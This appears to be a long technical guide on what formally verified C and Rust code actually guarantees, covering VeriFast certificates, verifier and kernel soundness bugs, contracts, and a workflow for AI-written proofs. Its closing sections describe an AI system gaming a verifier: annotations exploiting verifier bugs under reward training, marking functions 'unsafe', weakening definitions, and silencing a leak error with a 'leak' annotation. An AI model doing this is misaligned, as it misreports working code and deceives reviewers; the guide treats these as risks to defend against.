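Rust's aliasing rules forbid the last write here, although every write goes to a live variable of the right type. The compiler may optimise the program on the assumption that such forbidden writes never happen. Tas and Jacobs state that RefinedRust, Verus and Gillian-Rust ignore these rules and "are therefore unsound". Rocq's kernel would correctly accept RefinedRust's proof, but that proof would be about a more permissive language than the one the compiler implements. VeriFast does not fully check the rules either, and results obtained with its `-ignore_ref_creation` option hold only if the program obeys them. The testing tool Miri and the model checker Kani can detect some violations.

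### Certificates for single runs

VeriFast's developers have tried to keep the tool's speed and still get a proof that a kernel checks. They make VeriFast write a certificate, a proof for one successful run, which Rocq then checks, so they don't have to verify VeriFast itself. If a bug in VeriFast lets a faulty program pass, Rocq should reject the certificate.

Wils and Jacobs built the first prototype for C in 2021. Their example is the function from the previous section that counts down from 32767. The prototype uses CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that compilation adds no new behaviour. A CompCert tool first translates the file into Clight, a CompCert intermediate language. VeriFast then verifies the same file and writes out its own version of the program, the annotations and a proof script. Finally, Rocq checks everything.

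Inside Rocq, a function turns the program and its contract into one formula that contains every condition the symbolic execution has to check. VeriFast has recorded its calls to the solver, and the script proves each point again with Rocq's own arithmetic procedure, so nobody has to trust the solver's answers. One general theorem shows that if the formula holds, the program is correct in VeriFast's version of C, and a second extends this result to Clight.

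*Certifying C program correctness with respect to CH2O with VeriFast* (Wils and Jacobs, 2023) replaces Clight with CH2O, a formal semantics of the C11 standard. The new certificates apply to any compiler that follows the standard, not just CompCert. Because VeriFast and the CH2O tool parse the file separately, the script also proves that their two versions of the program correspond.

Neither prototype can certify `stack_pop`. Both accept only a single `main` function without arguments, and they don't support function calls, heap memory or any type other than `int`.

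### Hinted mirroring

Certificates for programs with pointers came in January 2026 with *Foundational VeriFast*, in which Jacobs presents an early version for Rust. Its example reverses a linked list through raw pointers. After a successful run, VeriFast writes a Rocq file with four definitions:

- `bodies` contains the program's functions in a slight variant of MIR, the simplified form into which the Rust compiler translates them.
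- `preds` contains the predicate definitions.
- `specs` contains each function's precondition and postcondition.
- `symex_trees` contains, for each function, an execution tree with hints about what VeriFast did on each path.

The file ends with one statement to prove, `bodies_are_correct preds specs symex_trees bodies`. `bodies_are_correct` is a partial Rocq reimplementation of VeriFast's symbolic execution. It repeats the original run, but uses a hint wherever VeriFast searched for a chunk or called the solver. Jacobs calls this method hinted mirroring.

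The hint `ConsumeChunk(k)` gives the position of the chunk to remove from the symbolic heap, counting from 0. Halfway through the list reversal, the function has just made the node at `original` point to the part that is already reversed. It then closes the predicate `llist` around that node:

```
heap before             0: points_to(original, reversed)
                        1: llist(next)
                        2: llist(reversed)

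//@ close llist(original);
   ConsumeChunk(0)      removes points_to(original, reversed)
                        leaves 0: llist(next), 1: llist(reversed)
   ConsumeChunk(1)      removes llist(reversed)
                        leaves 0: llist(next)

heap after              0: llist(original)
                        1: llist(next)
```

VeriFast found the heap chunks by using the solver to check whether their addresses matched. The replay in Rocq takes their positions from the hints, and Rocq has to prove that the chunks match. The hint `Done` marks a path that VeriFast abandoned as impossible, and Rocq has to prove that the path's facts contradict each other. Other hints record VeriFast's automatic steps, such as converting a chunk for an initialised variable into the more general form that a write requires.

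The hints need not be trusted, because a wrong position or an unjustified `Done` leaves a statement that Rocq cannot prove, and the certificate fails. After a correct run, the remaining statements are simple enough that one short, fixed script of basic proof steps can prove them.

Jacobs also proved in Rocq that if the replay succeeds, the program is correct according to an axiomatic semantics of MIR, a set of rules for what each instruction requires and does. He wrote these rules in Iris, a framework for separation logic in Rocq. The rules contain no VeriFast predicates or function contracts, so this soundness proof has to justify how the replay uses both. With a certificate, the user no longer has to trust VeriFast's symbolic execution or the solver, but still has to trust Rocq's kernel, the semantics and the exported file. That file must represent the program faithfully and contain contracts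 that state the right properties.

At publication, the certificates did not support loops, structs, generics or unwinding, which is Rust's clean-up after a panic. They also lacked lemmas, inductive datatypes, recursive mathematical functions and fractional permissions. A Rust version of the stack would have been out of reach. Nobody had validated the semantics against another model of Rust, and Jacobs reports one known error in it. MIR marks where the storage of each local variable begins and ends, but both VeriFast and the semantics ignore these marks and treat every local variable as alive for the whole function. Code like this could therefore pass:

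```rust
let p: *const i32;
{
    let x = 5;
    p = &raw const x;
}
let y = unsafe { *p };    // x no longer exists
```

A certificate would not reveal the mistake, because the semantics behind it has the same gap as the tool.

Jacobs intends the certificates to cover all of VeriFast eventually and wants to compare the semantics with Radium or with MiniRust, another formal model. In March 2026, Tas and Jacobs presented a logic for checking the aliasing rules in a small model language. They plan to add it to VeriFast, but they still have to add structs and prove the logic sound. None of this work yields a certificate for C code that uses the heap.

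### From the source file to the compiled program

Differences between VeriFast's C and the compiler's C have already forced changes to the tool. In *Breaking change* (2022), a message to VeriFast's users, Bart Jacobs announced the first of a series of them. He listed four ways in which compilers treat C as more than a notation for machine code:

- **Uninitialised memory:** a verifier cannot assume that it holds some unknown but stable value.
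- **Pointer provenance:** compilers may assume that pointers from two separate allocations differ, even if they contain the same address.
- **Padding:** the unused bytes between a struct's fields may not keep their contents.
- **Effective types:** compilers may assume that pointers of different types never refer to the same memory, unless the user sets `-fno-strict-aliasing`.

The first change stopped programs from reading uninitialised arrays. Code that passed an earlier version of VeriFast may therefore misbehave after optimisation, even if that version worked as its developers intended.

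The code that VeriFast checks must also be the code that ships. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library* (2025) explains that VeriFast users in that effort verify annotated copies of the library's code, and that the project can update the copies automatically when the library changes. In C the annotations are comments, so a developer can compile the verified file directly, but has to use the same headers and macro settings as in the verification.

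The compiler must also translate the program correctly. CompCert's proof covers most of this step, but few products use CompCert. A proof about the compiled binary, like the one for the teaching kernel xv6, removes the need to trust the compiler.

### A buffer overflow beneath verified code

A compiled program also relies on the memory allocator, the libraries, the operating system and the processor. An experiment from April 2026 shows how a fault in one of these can affect verified code. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original.

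kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know that the code was verified, and had it attack the library with fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified code.

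A heap buffer overflow was found in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To allocate an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime allocates 23 bytes and reads far more data into them. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file triggered the error, which affected every version of Lean up to that time.

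The file's oversized length field reached the runtime through lean-zip's unverified archive parser, which did not check the length against the file's actual size. The missing check also let an attacker crash the program by exhausting its memory. kirancodes.me compares the result with a 2011 study of C compilers, in which random testing found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

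For a C library checked with VeriFast, the code that must be trusted includes the standard library, including `malloc`, and any other function whose contract VeriFast assumes. Fuzzing the finished program with a memory-error detector is a good way to test this code, because the fuzzer runs verified and unverified code together.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such faults systematically. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. By reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs:

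| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the proved part and its environment | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a client's whole request, and crashed when it did not |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion in a Chapar client repeated the condition just tested, so it was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

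*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports no bugs in the protocol implementations after more than eight months of searching, although distributed protocols are notoriously hard to get right. Three of the 11 bugs it found in the connecting code involved resource limits. One of these was a stack overflow, which VeriFast would not detect either.

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Its servers recognised repeated requests and carried them out only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the intended guarantee differently.

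The fault in IronFleet's build tool was more alarming because the tool could pass any program, even one that asserted `false`. It stopped reading the verifier's output after the summary line, so it missed the message that the prover had crashed. The crash happened because the distribution combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. In another case, a user who interrupted verification on Linux or macOS got a report with no errors. Both faults were outside the code that checks proofs.

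Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the verification set-up with inputs that must fail. A recipient could first check that VeriFast rejects the version of `stack_dispose` with the planted use-after-free, using the same installation and script as for the delivered code. Jacobs and colleagues publish signed records that let users confirm that a downloaded copy of VeriFast came from the project's own build process.

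### Soundness bugs in kernels and verifiers

Kernels have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that allowed a proof of `False`, from which any theorem follows. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July, Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit that bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

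The other bug was more serious because, according to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, it worked even against the recommended procedure. The kernel failed to check certain unused parameters in data type definitions. Nanoda, an independent checker, did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* calls the kernel bug an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory, and dates the first fix to one hour after the report.

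An error outside the kernel can be just as misleading. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct because of a fault in a low-level string function. The people who found the fault were using GPT-5.6 to review code.

A small kernel still has an advantage, because people can write a second one. Lean (2026) has several independent kernels, and any disagreement between them points to a bug. VeriFast has no comparable second implementation for C.

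For larger verifiers, researchers rely on fuzzing. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports 50 bugs that fuzzing exposed in Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C. It also describes soundness bugs in commercial tools that chip makers trust when approving hardware designs. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) applies fuzzing to VerCors, a verifier similar to VeriFast, but focuses on crashes, which are less dangerous than false reports of success.

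### When the author optimises for acceptance

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* expresses some doubt that bugs in verifiers are dangerous in practice. This doubt is reasonable for code that people write in good faith, because a programmer's mistake leads to a false success only if it happens to coincide with a bug in the verifier.

This is less reassuring if the author keeps submitting attempts until one passes. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and q the probability that it is wrong but passes because of a bug. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is then q / (p + q). If p is 0.5 and q is 0.0001, about one accepted program in 5,000 is wrong. With the same verifier, if the task is so hard that p is also 0.0001, half of the accepted programs are wrong.

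Training can raise q as well. Rewarding an AI system whenever the verifier accepts its output reinforces whatever gets accepted, including annotations that trigger a bug in the verifier. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Some systems can also find such bugs when people ask them to, as the discoveries in Lean show. Fonseca and colleagues remarked in 2017 that correct verification tools matter even more when the programmer is an adversary. A recipient of AI-written code should take the same precautions as with an adversarial programmer, whatever the system's motives.

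### Components and precautions

| Component | What its failure would allow | How to reduce reliance on it |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFast's own code | A pass for code with heap errors or broken contracts | Check the list of known unsoundnesses; use a certificate where one is available, or a foundational verifier |
| SMT solver | Use of the wrong heap chunk, or a path that goes unchecked | Run the file with both Redux and Z3; use a certificate |
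| Installation and scripts | A success message after a failed or partial run | Rerun the check on a trusted installation; include a file that must fail |
| Proof assistant's kernel, if used | A proof of a false theorem | Update it; recheck the proof with an independent checker |
| Translation into the proof assistant | A valid proof about a different program | Compare the exported program with the source, or prove that they correspond |
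| Model of C or Rust | A valid proof that does not hold after compiler optimisation | Use a recent VeriFast; set `-fno-strict-aliasing` for C; test Rust code with Miri |
| Compiler | Machine code that does not match the source | Use CompCert, or verify the binary |
| Runtime, libraries and operating system | Memory errors beneath or next to the verified code | Fuzz the whole program; verify the code that handles untrusted input |
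| Hardware | Wrong results from correct machine code | Test on the target device; add redundancy where failures are costly |

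## Which parts of the specification must be trusted

Annotated programs often contain more specification than code, so a verifier would save little work if the recipient had to read every contract as closely as the code. For memory safety, the recipient doesn't need to read most contracts, because a mistake in one either makes VeriFast report an error or does no harm. The recipient still needs to read contracts at the interface with unverified code and statements that VeriFast accepts without proof.

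### A guarantee that mentions no contracts

If VeriFast accepts every function in a closed program (one with no unverified callers) and the precondition of `main` is `true`, then no execution of the program misuses memory. The precondition `true` means that `main` needs no memory and no facts to start with. Vogels and colleagues prove a soundness theorem of this kind for a main command that starts with an empty heap.

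Write Γ for a list that gives each function a contract. The claim then has this form:

```
If there is some Γ such that
    the precondition of main in Γ is true, and
    the body of every function meets its contract in Γ,
        provided that the functions it calls meet theirs,
then no execution of the program misuses memory.
```

Γ appears only in the "if" part, so any Γ that passes is sufficient, regardless of who wrote it or what they meant by it. The contracts are like the intermediate lemmas in a mathematical proof. A reader who trusts the proof checker has to understand the theorem but can skip the lemmas.

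The argument works even though VeriFast relies on the contract of `g` when it checks `f`, and may rely on the contract of `f` when it checks `g`. If some execution went wrong, there would be a first moment at which a function misused memory, made a call without meeting the precondition, or returned without meeting its own postcondition. Every contract held until then, so the running function started in a state that satisfied its precondition, and every call it had completed returned as the contract states. VeriFast's symbolic execution of that function covers all such runs, so it would have reported an error at this step. The precondition of `main` is met at the start because it is `true`, which holds in every state.

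### How VeriFast catches a wrong internal contract

Call a contract internal if VeriFast verifies both the function and all its callers. VeriFast then uses each half of the contract twice:

| | When checking the function's body | When checking a call |
|---|---|---|
| **Precondition** | VeriFast assumes it | VeriFast must prove it |
| **Postcondition** | VeriFast must prove it | VeriFast assumes it |

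A stronger precondition makes a function's body easier to verify but its calls harder, and a stronger postcondition has the opposite effect.

Jacobs shows this in his tutorial on unsafe Rust with a function `set_balance`, which writes to the balance field of an account record. The `main` function allocates the record, calls `set_balance` and frees the record. The first contract has `true` as both precondition and postcondition, and VeriFast rejects the write because the function does not own the field. The second contract requires the field but does not return it, so VeriFast reports a leak. A `leak` command in the body suppresses that error, but VeriFast then rejects `main` for freeing the record, because `main` no longer owns the field. Both functions pass only when the postcondition returns the field.

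The stack from the earlier sections behaves in the same way. Suppose an AI system writes this contract for `stack_pop`:

```c
int stack_pop(struct stack *s);
//@ requires stack(s, ?count) &*& 0 < count;
//@ ensures stack(s, count);          // should be count - 1
```

A caller that relied on this postcondition could pop a one-element stack twice, and the second pop would dereference a null pointer. But the body of `stack_pop` does not verify. After `free(n)`, the symbolic heap contains `nodes(t, count - 1)`, but closing `stack(s, count)` requires `nodes(t, count)`, so VeriFast would have to prove that `count - 1` equals `count`.

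VeriFast can accept a postcondition that states too little. For instance, the correct contract of `stack_pop` doesn't specify the return value. This can't cause a memory error in a verified caller. If the caller used the returned number as an array index, VeriFast would require a proof that the index was within bounds. Since the contract of `stack_pop` gives no bounds, the caller would have to test the number first.

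The list-reversal program in *Foundational VeriFast* is a complete example. Its contracts specify only that lists are well-formed. Its `main` function builds a list of three nodes and reverses it twice, and the program would be memory safe even if the reversing function returned its argument unchanged.

### A precondition that nobody can meet

The most extreme bad precondition is `false`:

```c
void stack_reset(struct stack *s)
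//@ requires false;
//@ ensures emp;
{
    free(s);
    s->head = 0;        // use after free
}
```

VeriFast accepts this function whatever its body contains. It adds `false` to the path condition, finds a contradiction and drops the path before reaching the first statement.

In a closed program this does no harm. To accept a call to `stack_reset`, VeriFast would have to prove `false` first, which is possible only on a path that no execution can take, so `stack_reset` is dead code.

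The same function is dangerous in a C library. The compiler ignores the contract, so an unverified client can call `stack_reset` and corrupt memory. VeriFast's report is still correct, but it covers no calls to this function.

Reasonable preconditions create the same problem on a smaller scale. An unverified client can call `stack_pop` on an empty stack, although the contract requires `0 < count`, and the function will then read through a null pointer. Nothing makes such clients obey an exported precondition, so someone has to read it, decide whether client programmers can reasonably follow it, and add it to the library's documentation.

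The reader can sometimes skip the definitions behind the precondition. Suppose the library also has a verified function `stack_create`, whose postcondition is `stack(result, 0)`. Clients can then treat `stack` as a token whose contents they never need to know, as long as they leave the stack's memory alone. They get one from `stack_create`, add 1 to its count for each push, subtract 1 for each pop, and stop using it after `stack_dispose`. But if clients prepare the memory themselves, for instance by passing in a buffer, someone has to read the definition of the predicate that describes it, because that definition determines how large the buffer must be and whether the client has to initialise it.

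Exported postconditions also affect the client's safety. The client programmer needs to know whether a function may return null or requires the caller to free the result.

A program may not be closed even if every C function in it passes VeriFast. The kernel calls a device driver's functions, and hardware triggers interrupt handlers. VeriFast does not check that the preconditions of these functions hold when they are called from outside the program.

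### What VeriFast accepts without proof

The argument for closed programs also assumes that everything the verified functions rely on is true. VeriFast's documentation identifies several kinds of statement that the tool does not prove.

**Contracts of unverified functions.** VeriFast checks that a program respects the contracts of the library functions it calls. It does not check that those functions do what their contracts state. Consider this contract for a system function, where `chars` describes an array of characters:

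```c
int read_packet(char *buffer, int size);
//@ requires chars(buffer, size, _) &*& 0 < size;
//@ ensures chars(buffer, size, _) &*& 0 <= result &*& result < size;
```

A verified caller may mark the end of the data with `buffer[result] = 0`. If the function returns -1 when the network fails, contrary to its contract, the caller writes to the byte before the buffer. VeriFast can't detect this because it doesn't have the function's body to check against the contract. The USB keyboard driver's proof also relies on unchecked contracts for kernel interfaces.

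In a C project with several files, a contract in a header is internal only if VeriFast has also verified the file that contains the function's body. The contract must also be the same in that file and in the file that calls the function. According to its documentation on C files, VeriFast checks for this by rejecting a header whose contents depend on macros that a file defined before including it.

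The annotation grammars for both C and Rust let an author declare a lemma without proving it, and VeriFast's own libraries do this. The tool's list library declares the associativity of `append` without proof, according to VeriFast's Rust reference, which then supplies one. FreeRTOS's *Verified pxPortInitialiseStack for new version of stack predicate* contains an expanded copy of VeriFast's `malloc.h`, where an unproved lemma produces the assertion `malloc_block(0, 0)` from nothing. The lemma reflects the standard C rule that a program may free a null pointer.

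Lemmas that ship with VeriFast are part of the tool, but any lemma declared without a body in the delivered files is a claim by the AI system. VeriFast's termination check rejects the recursive lemma `anything`, which would prove `false`. If the author declares the same lemma without a body, VeriFast has no proof to check.

An `assume` command adds a fact to the path condition without proof. Rust functions can also have an `assume_correct` clause alongside the precondition and postcondition. VeriFast then assumes the function is correct, so there is no more assurance of its correctness than for an unverified library function, even though its source is in the file.

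The options that disable checks for arithmetic overflow and Rust's aliasing rules restrict the guarantee, as described earlier. The `-ignore_unwind_paths` option skips checking the clean-up that Rust performs after a panic. According to Jacobs's tutorial, this is sound only if the developer compiles the program with `-C panic=abort`, which makes a panic end the program immediately. The tutorial describes `-assume_no_provenance` as unsound. Its examples set `ignore_unwind_paths` in a comment at the top of the source file, so the recipient has to look for options there as well as on the command line.

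**The match between verified and shipped code.** A result applies only to the source text that VeriFast checked. If the author changed the code to make it easier to verify, someone has to establish that the shipped version behaves the same way.

All this comes on top of the tool itself, the compiler and the rest of the trusted base from the previous section.

### Contracts generated from Rust types

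Unverified callers can violate a C library's contracts because the C compiler does not enforce them. Rust's compiler prevents code without `unsafe` blocks from dereferencing raw pointers or calling unsafe functions, and it checks how that code uses references and transfers ownership. A Rust module can therefore be safe for callers that have not been verified with VeriFast, as long as the module's functions fulfil what their types imply.

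RustBelt, a research project on the foundations of Rust, defined in separation logic what it means to own a value of each type. A function is *semantically well-typed* if, given ownership of its arguments, it runs without undefined behaviour and returns ownership of its result. This definition concerns only what the function does, so it also applies to functions with `unsafe` blocks. RustBelt proved that any function without `unsafe` blocks that passes the type checker is semantically well-typed. If every module that does use `unsafe` is also verified to be semantically well-typed, the whole program is free of undefined behaviour.

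VeriFast turns this definition into a contract. When a Rust function is not marked `unsafe`, the author does not have to write a precondition or postcondition, because the tool generates both from the parameter types and the return type. VeriFast's reference demonstrates this with a faulty function for replacing a value, shown here with small changes:

```rust
fn replace<T>(dest: &mut T, src: T) -> T {
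    let p = dest as *mut T;
    unsafe {
        let old = p.read();
        p.write(src);
        p.read()            // should be old
    }
}
```

The function should store `src` in `dest` and return the old value. Instead, it returns a copy of the new one. The Rust compiler accepts it. Without the parts that deal with threads, the generated contract is:

```
requires   *dest |-> ?d0  &*&  own(d0)  &*&  own(src)
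ensures    *dest |-> ?d1  &*&  own(d1)  &*&  own(result)
```

The assertion `own(v)` stands for ownership of the value `v` and any memory it controls. VeriFast runs the body as follows:

```
at the start        *dest |-> d0,   own(d0), own(src)
after p.write(src)  *dest |-> src,  own(d0), own(src)
at the return       d1 is src and result is src

needed              *dest |-> src,  own(src), own(src)
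```

The postcondition requires two separate copies of `own(src)`, but the function has only one, so VeriFast reports an error. If the last line returns `old`, the postcondition requires `own(src)` and `own(d0)`, and the function has both.

The error matters when `T` is a type such as `String`, which keeps its text on the heap. After the faulty call, `dest` and the returned value would both own the same block. Rust frees a string's memory automatically when its owner goes out of scope, so the program would free the block twice.

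An author can still write a contract for a safe function, for example because other verified functions need more information than the types provide. VeriFast then checks that the written contract implies the generated one. It does this by simulating a function that has the generated contract and simply calls a function with the written one. In terms of the two operations from symbolic execution, it

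1. produces the generated precondition,
2. consumes the written precondition,
3. produces the written postcondition, and
4. consumes the generated postcondition.

A safe function with `requires false` fails at step 2, because ownership of the arguments does not imply `false`. A safe Rust version of `stack_pop` could not require `0 < count` either, because a stack's type allows an empty stack. The function would have to handle that case, for instance by returning `None`. The same check applies to `main`, so an AI system can't give a safe `main` function a precondition that hides its errors.

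A module can also define what ownership means for its own types. Ownership of a linked list, for example, might require that the list owns its nodes and that its length field matches their number. If the module defined ownership as `false`, every function that took a list would pass without a real check, but no verified function could return one. As long as the type's fields are private, clients can't build a list any other way. VeriFast also requires proofs that the definition fits with the rest of the language. For instance, if the type is marked as safe to send to another thread and its ownership depends on the current thread, VeriFast requires a proof that ownership can move between threads.

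This foundation has gaps. RustBelt's original proof covers a simplified version of Rust without destructors, unwinding or the aliasing rules. According to VeriFast's reference, there are also known problems with the proof that the tool requires for variance. Variance is the set of rules for when Rust may use one type in place of another that differs only in its lifetimes.

### What unsafe functions still need

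VeriFast does not generate a contract for a function marked `unsafe`, so the author must write one. If the function is private to the module and VeriFast checks all its callers, the contract does not have to be trusted. If the function is public, a person must review its precondition, as in a C library. Client programmers must put calls to it in an `unsafe` block, which makes those calls easy to find.

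The `unsafe` marker also deserves review, because an AI system that can't verify a safe function could mark it `unsafe` and add a strong precondition. VeriFast might then accept the function, but its callers would become responsible for meeting that precondition.

Tools that don't need a contract for every function leave a different uncertainty. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues report that the model checker Kani found no errors in 622 unsafe functions that had no contracts, on all inputs valid for their types. Either these functions can't cause the errors Kani checks for, or Kani's checks don't cover what makes them unsafe. Telling which is true takes human review or another tool.

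### The linked list in Rust's standard library

Rust's guarantee of memory safety depends on its standard library, which has about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 safe functions that use unsafe code. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation launched a public contest to verify the library. Contestants can use several tools and earn rewards for specific tasks. As of 2026, contributors had completed more than 50 proofs with VeriFast, a small number for a library of nearly 34,000 functions.

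The best-documented VeriFast proof concerns `LinkedList`, a doubly linked list whose operations work on raw pointers. Cook and colleagues report that it verifies 19 functions directly and implies the soundness of five more. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) notes that, unlike the contest's many model-checking results, this proof shows that the verified functions are free of undefined behaviour for any well-typed caller.

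In the proof, the safe function `push_front` calls an unsafe internal helper, `push_front_node`. The helper's contract requires a list and a separately allocated node, and guarantees a list with that node at the front. Nobody outside the module has to trust this contract. If it guaranteed too much, the helper would fail verification, and if it guaranteed too little, `push_front` would fail verification against the contract that VeriFast generates from that function's type.

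Bart Jacobs submitted the proof in January 2025 under his GitHub name, btj. In *VeriFast solution for Challenge 5 (linked_list.rs)* (btj, 2025), he explains that "correctness" in his overview of the functions means only that each one meets a specification strong enough to verify its callers. He also lists what the proof takes for granted:

- It contains a few `assume` statements.
- It assumes that two small functions are correct. One copies an allocator, and the other calls a function supplied by the user.
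- It ignores unwinding after a panic.
- It holds only for Linux on x64 processors, the platform on which the project runs VeriFast.

In July 2025, almost six months after the submission, Jacobs discovered that his contract for the library function `Box::leak` was wrong. `Box::leak` gives up ownership of a heap block without freeing it. The contract did not rule out a block that outlives the allocator it came from, so the proof is not valid for programs that use an allocator other than the global one. VeriFast had accepted the proof because it had no body of `Box::leak` to check the contract against. Jacobs is VeriFast's lead developer, and he made this mistake in a contract for a well-known function, so an AI-written contract for an obscure system call deserves at least as much suspicion.

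Jacobs had changed the library's code, partly because VeriFast supports only one of Rust's loop forms and partly to make room for annotations, so the match with the shipped source needed a separate check. At first, reviewers would have had to compare the two versions by hand. By June 2025 he had written a refinement checker, which proves that every behaviour of the original code is also a behaviour of the modified code, so if the modified code has no memory errors, neither does the original. The project now runs VeriFast on the modified code, then uses the refinement checker to relate that code to a copy of the original, and finally runs a plain text comparison to confirm that the copy matches the current library.

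The five functions that the proof covers indirectly contain no `unsafe` blocks, call only semantically well-typed functions and do not directly change any fields. The last condition is necessary because safe code inside the module can access private fields. A line such as `self.len = 99` would type-check but leave a list that breaks the contracts of the verified functions. The proof covers only part of `LinkedList`, so its guarantee depends on the module's other functions not changing fields in this way.

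Cook and colleagues also note that the proof could miss violations of the aliasing rules for mutable references. The contest as a whole has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library, but the VeriFast proofs revealed missing `unsafe` markers, which the maintainers have since added. Safe code can call a function that lacks the marker, so a missing marker is a fault in the specification.

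Jacobs, Smans and Piessens also list a partial proof of `RawVec`, which manages the memory of Rust's growable arrays, and proofs of simplified versions of `Cell`, `RefCell`, `Rc`, `Arc` and `Mutex`. The full `Arc`, which lets threads share a value, remains an open challenge in the contest.

### Why functional correctness needs more readers

VeriFast proves the same memory-safety property for every program, and the contracts are only a means of proving it. For functional correctness, the contract itself defines what is proved, namely that the function returns what its postcondition states. VeriFast can't check whether that is what the users want, so a person has to read the postcondition and every definition it uses.

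This applies even to the `replace` function from VeriFast's documentation. Suppose it handled only 32-bit integers. An integer controls no memory, so `own(v)` would be `true`, and VeriFast would accept the faulty version against its generated contract. The function would be memory safe but return the wrong number, because generated contracts cover only what Rust's types cover, and the types don't specify which integer the function should return.

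The reader needs to check only the top-level contracts, which users rely on, and whatever those contracts refer to. For the postcondition `Nodes(result, reverse(nodes))` of the list reversal in VeriFast's Rust reference, that means the predicate `Nodes`, the function `reverse`, the function `append` that `reverse` uses, and the list datatype. The reader can skip the loop invariant, any lemmas that VeriFast has proved, and the contracts of helper functions, because a mistake in any of these can't make VeriFast accept a false top-level contract.

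A mistake in a definition can change the meaning of every contract that uses it. VeriFast's documentation on C files contains such a mistake. Its example of a recursive definition gives the length of an empty list as 0 and the length of a nonempty list as the length of its tail, without adding 1, so every list has length 0. The definition still satisfies all of VeriFast's rules for recursive functions, because those rules are meant to ensure that the function is well defined.

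Suppose an AI system used this definition in a contract for a function that counts the elements of a stack:

```c
int stack_size(struct stack *s);
//@ requires stack(s, ?values);
//@ ensures stack(s, values) &*& result == length(values);
```

A function that always returned 0 would satisfy the contract, given a short lemma that `length(values)` is 0, while a function that counted correctly would fail. A human programmer would probably notice that correct code did not verify and look for the mistake in the definition. An AI system that keeps revising the code until VeriFast accepts it might end up with a function that returns 0. The same definition could not cause a memory error in a closed program, however many internal contracts used it.

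The top-level contract of a closed program usually doesn't specify the program's results. The `main` functions in VeriFast's Rust tutorial all have the postcondition `true`, so even a program whose helper functions have detailed contracts has no specification of its output. VeriFast can represent the state of the outside world as chunks, which lets a contract for `main` describe input and output. The reader must then also check the contracts of the input and output functions, because they define what it means to print a number or send a packet.

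Preconditions matter for functional correctness too. A sorting function can have a perfect postcondition and still be useless if its precondition requires the input to be sorted already.

The table shows which contracts and definitions a person must read in three common cases. In all three, the recipient must also check the contracts of unverified functions, unproved lemmas, assumptions, disabled checks, and whether the verified code matches the shipped source.

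| | Memory safety | Functional correctness |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed program** | Only the precondition of `main`, which must be `true` | The contract of `main`, including its description of input and output, and every definition it uses |
| **C library with unverified callers** | The precondition of every exported function, definitions that describe memory supplied by clients, and postconditions on null results and on who frees memory | The full contract of every exported function, and every definition it uses |
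| **Safe Rust module whose clients use no `unsafe` code** | None for safe functions if the proof covers the whole module, because VeriFast generates or checks their contracts from the types | A written contract for every public function whose results matter, and every definition it uses |

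## Having an AI write the code, contracts and proofs

An AI system can write C for VeriFast by trial and error. It writes code and annotations, VeriFast reports the first error it finds, and the system revises its work until VeriFast reports none. Because the process stops once VeriFast accepts the work, the recipient has to decide beforehand which statements the AI may not change.

### The loop

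For the stack library, most of those statements fit in a header file:

```c
// stack.h: the AI may read this file but not change it
struct stack;
//@ predicate stack(struct stack *s, int count);

struct stack *stack_create();
//@ requires emp;
//@ ensures stack(result, 0);

// stack_push, stack_pop and stack_dispose follow,
// with the same contracts as before
```

The header declares the predicate `stack` and leaves its definition to the AI, which may choose any data structure. This is enough for memory safety because clients only pass the predicate from one call to the next. If the contracts also specified the returned values, the header would have to define the mathematical lists and functions used in those contracts.

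The work then goes as follows:

1. A person fixes the header, the contracts of any library functions that VeriFast will not verify, and the VeriFast command line.
2. The AI writes `stack.c`, including the function bodies, the definition of `stack`, the contracts of helper functions, the loop invariants and the lemmas.
3. A script runs VeriFast on the result.
4. If VeriFast reports an error, the script passes the message and the symbolic heap to the AI, which revises `stack.c`.
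5. If VeriFast reports no errors, the script compares the fixed files and the command line with the originals. It also lists every `assume`, `leak` and unproved lemma in `stack.c` for a person to read.

The list in step 5 matters even if the header is intact. Suppose the AI's first `stack_dispose` contains the use-after-free bug from the earlier example. The AI should save the pointer before it frees the node, but it could also delete the call to `free`. VeriFast would then report a leak, and one more annotation would silence it:

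```c
    while (n != 0)
    //@ invariant nodes(n, _);
    {
        //@ open nodes(n, _);
        struct node *old = n;
        n = n->next;
        /*@ leak old->value |-> _ &*& old->next |-> _
                 &*& malloc_block_node(old); @*/
    }
```

This version is memory safe and meets the header's contract, but it never frees a node.

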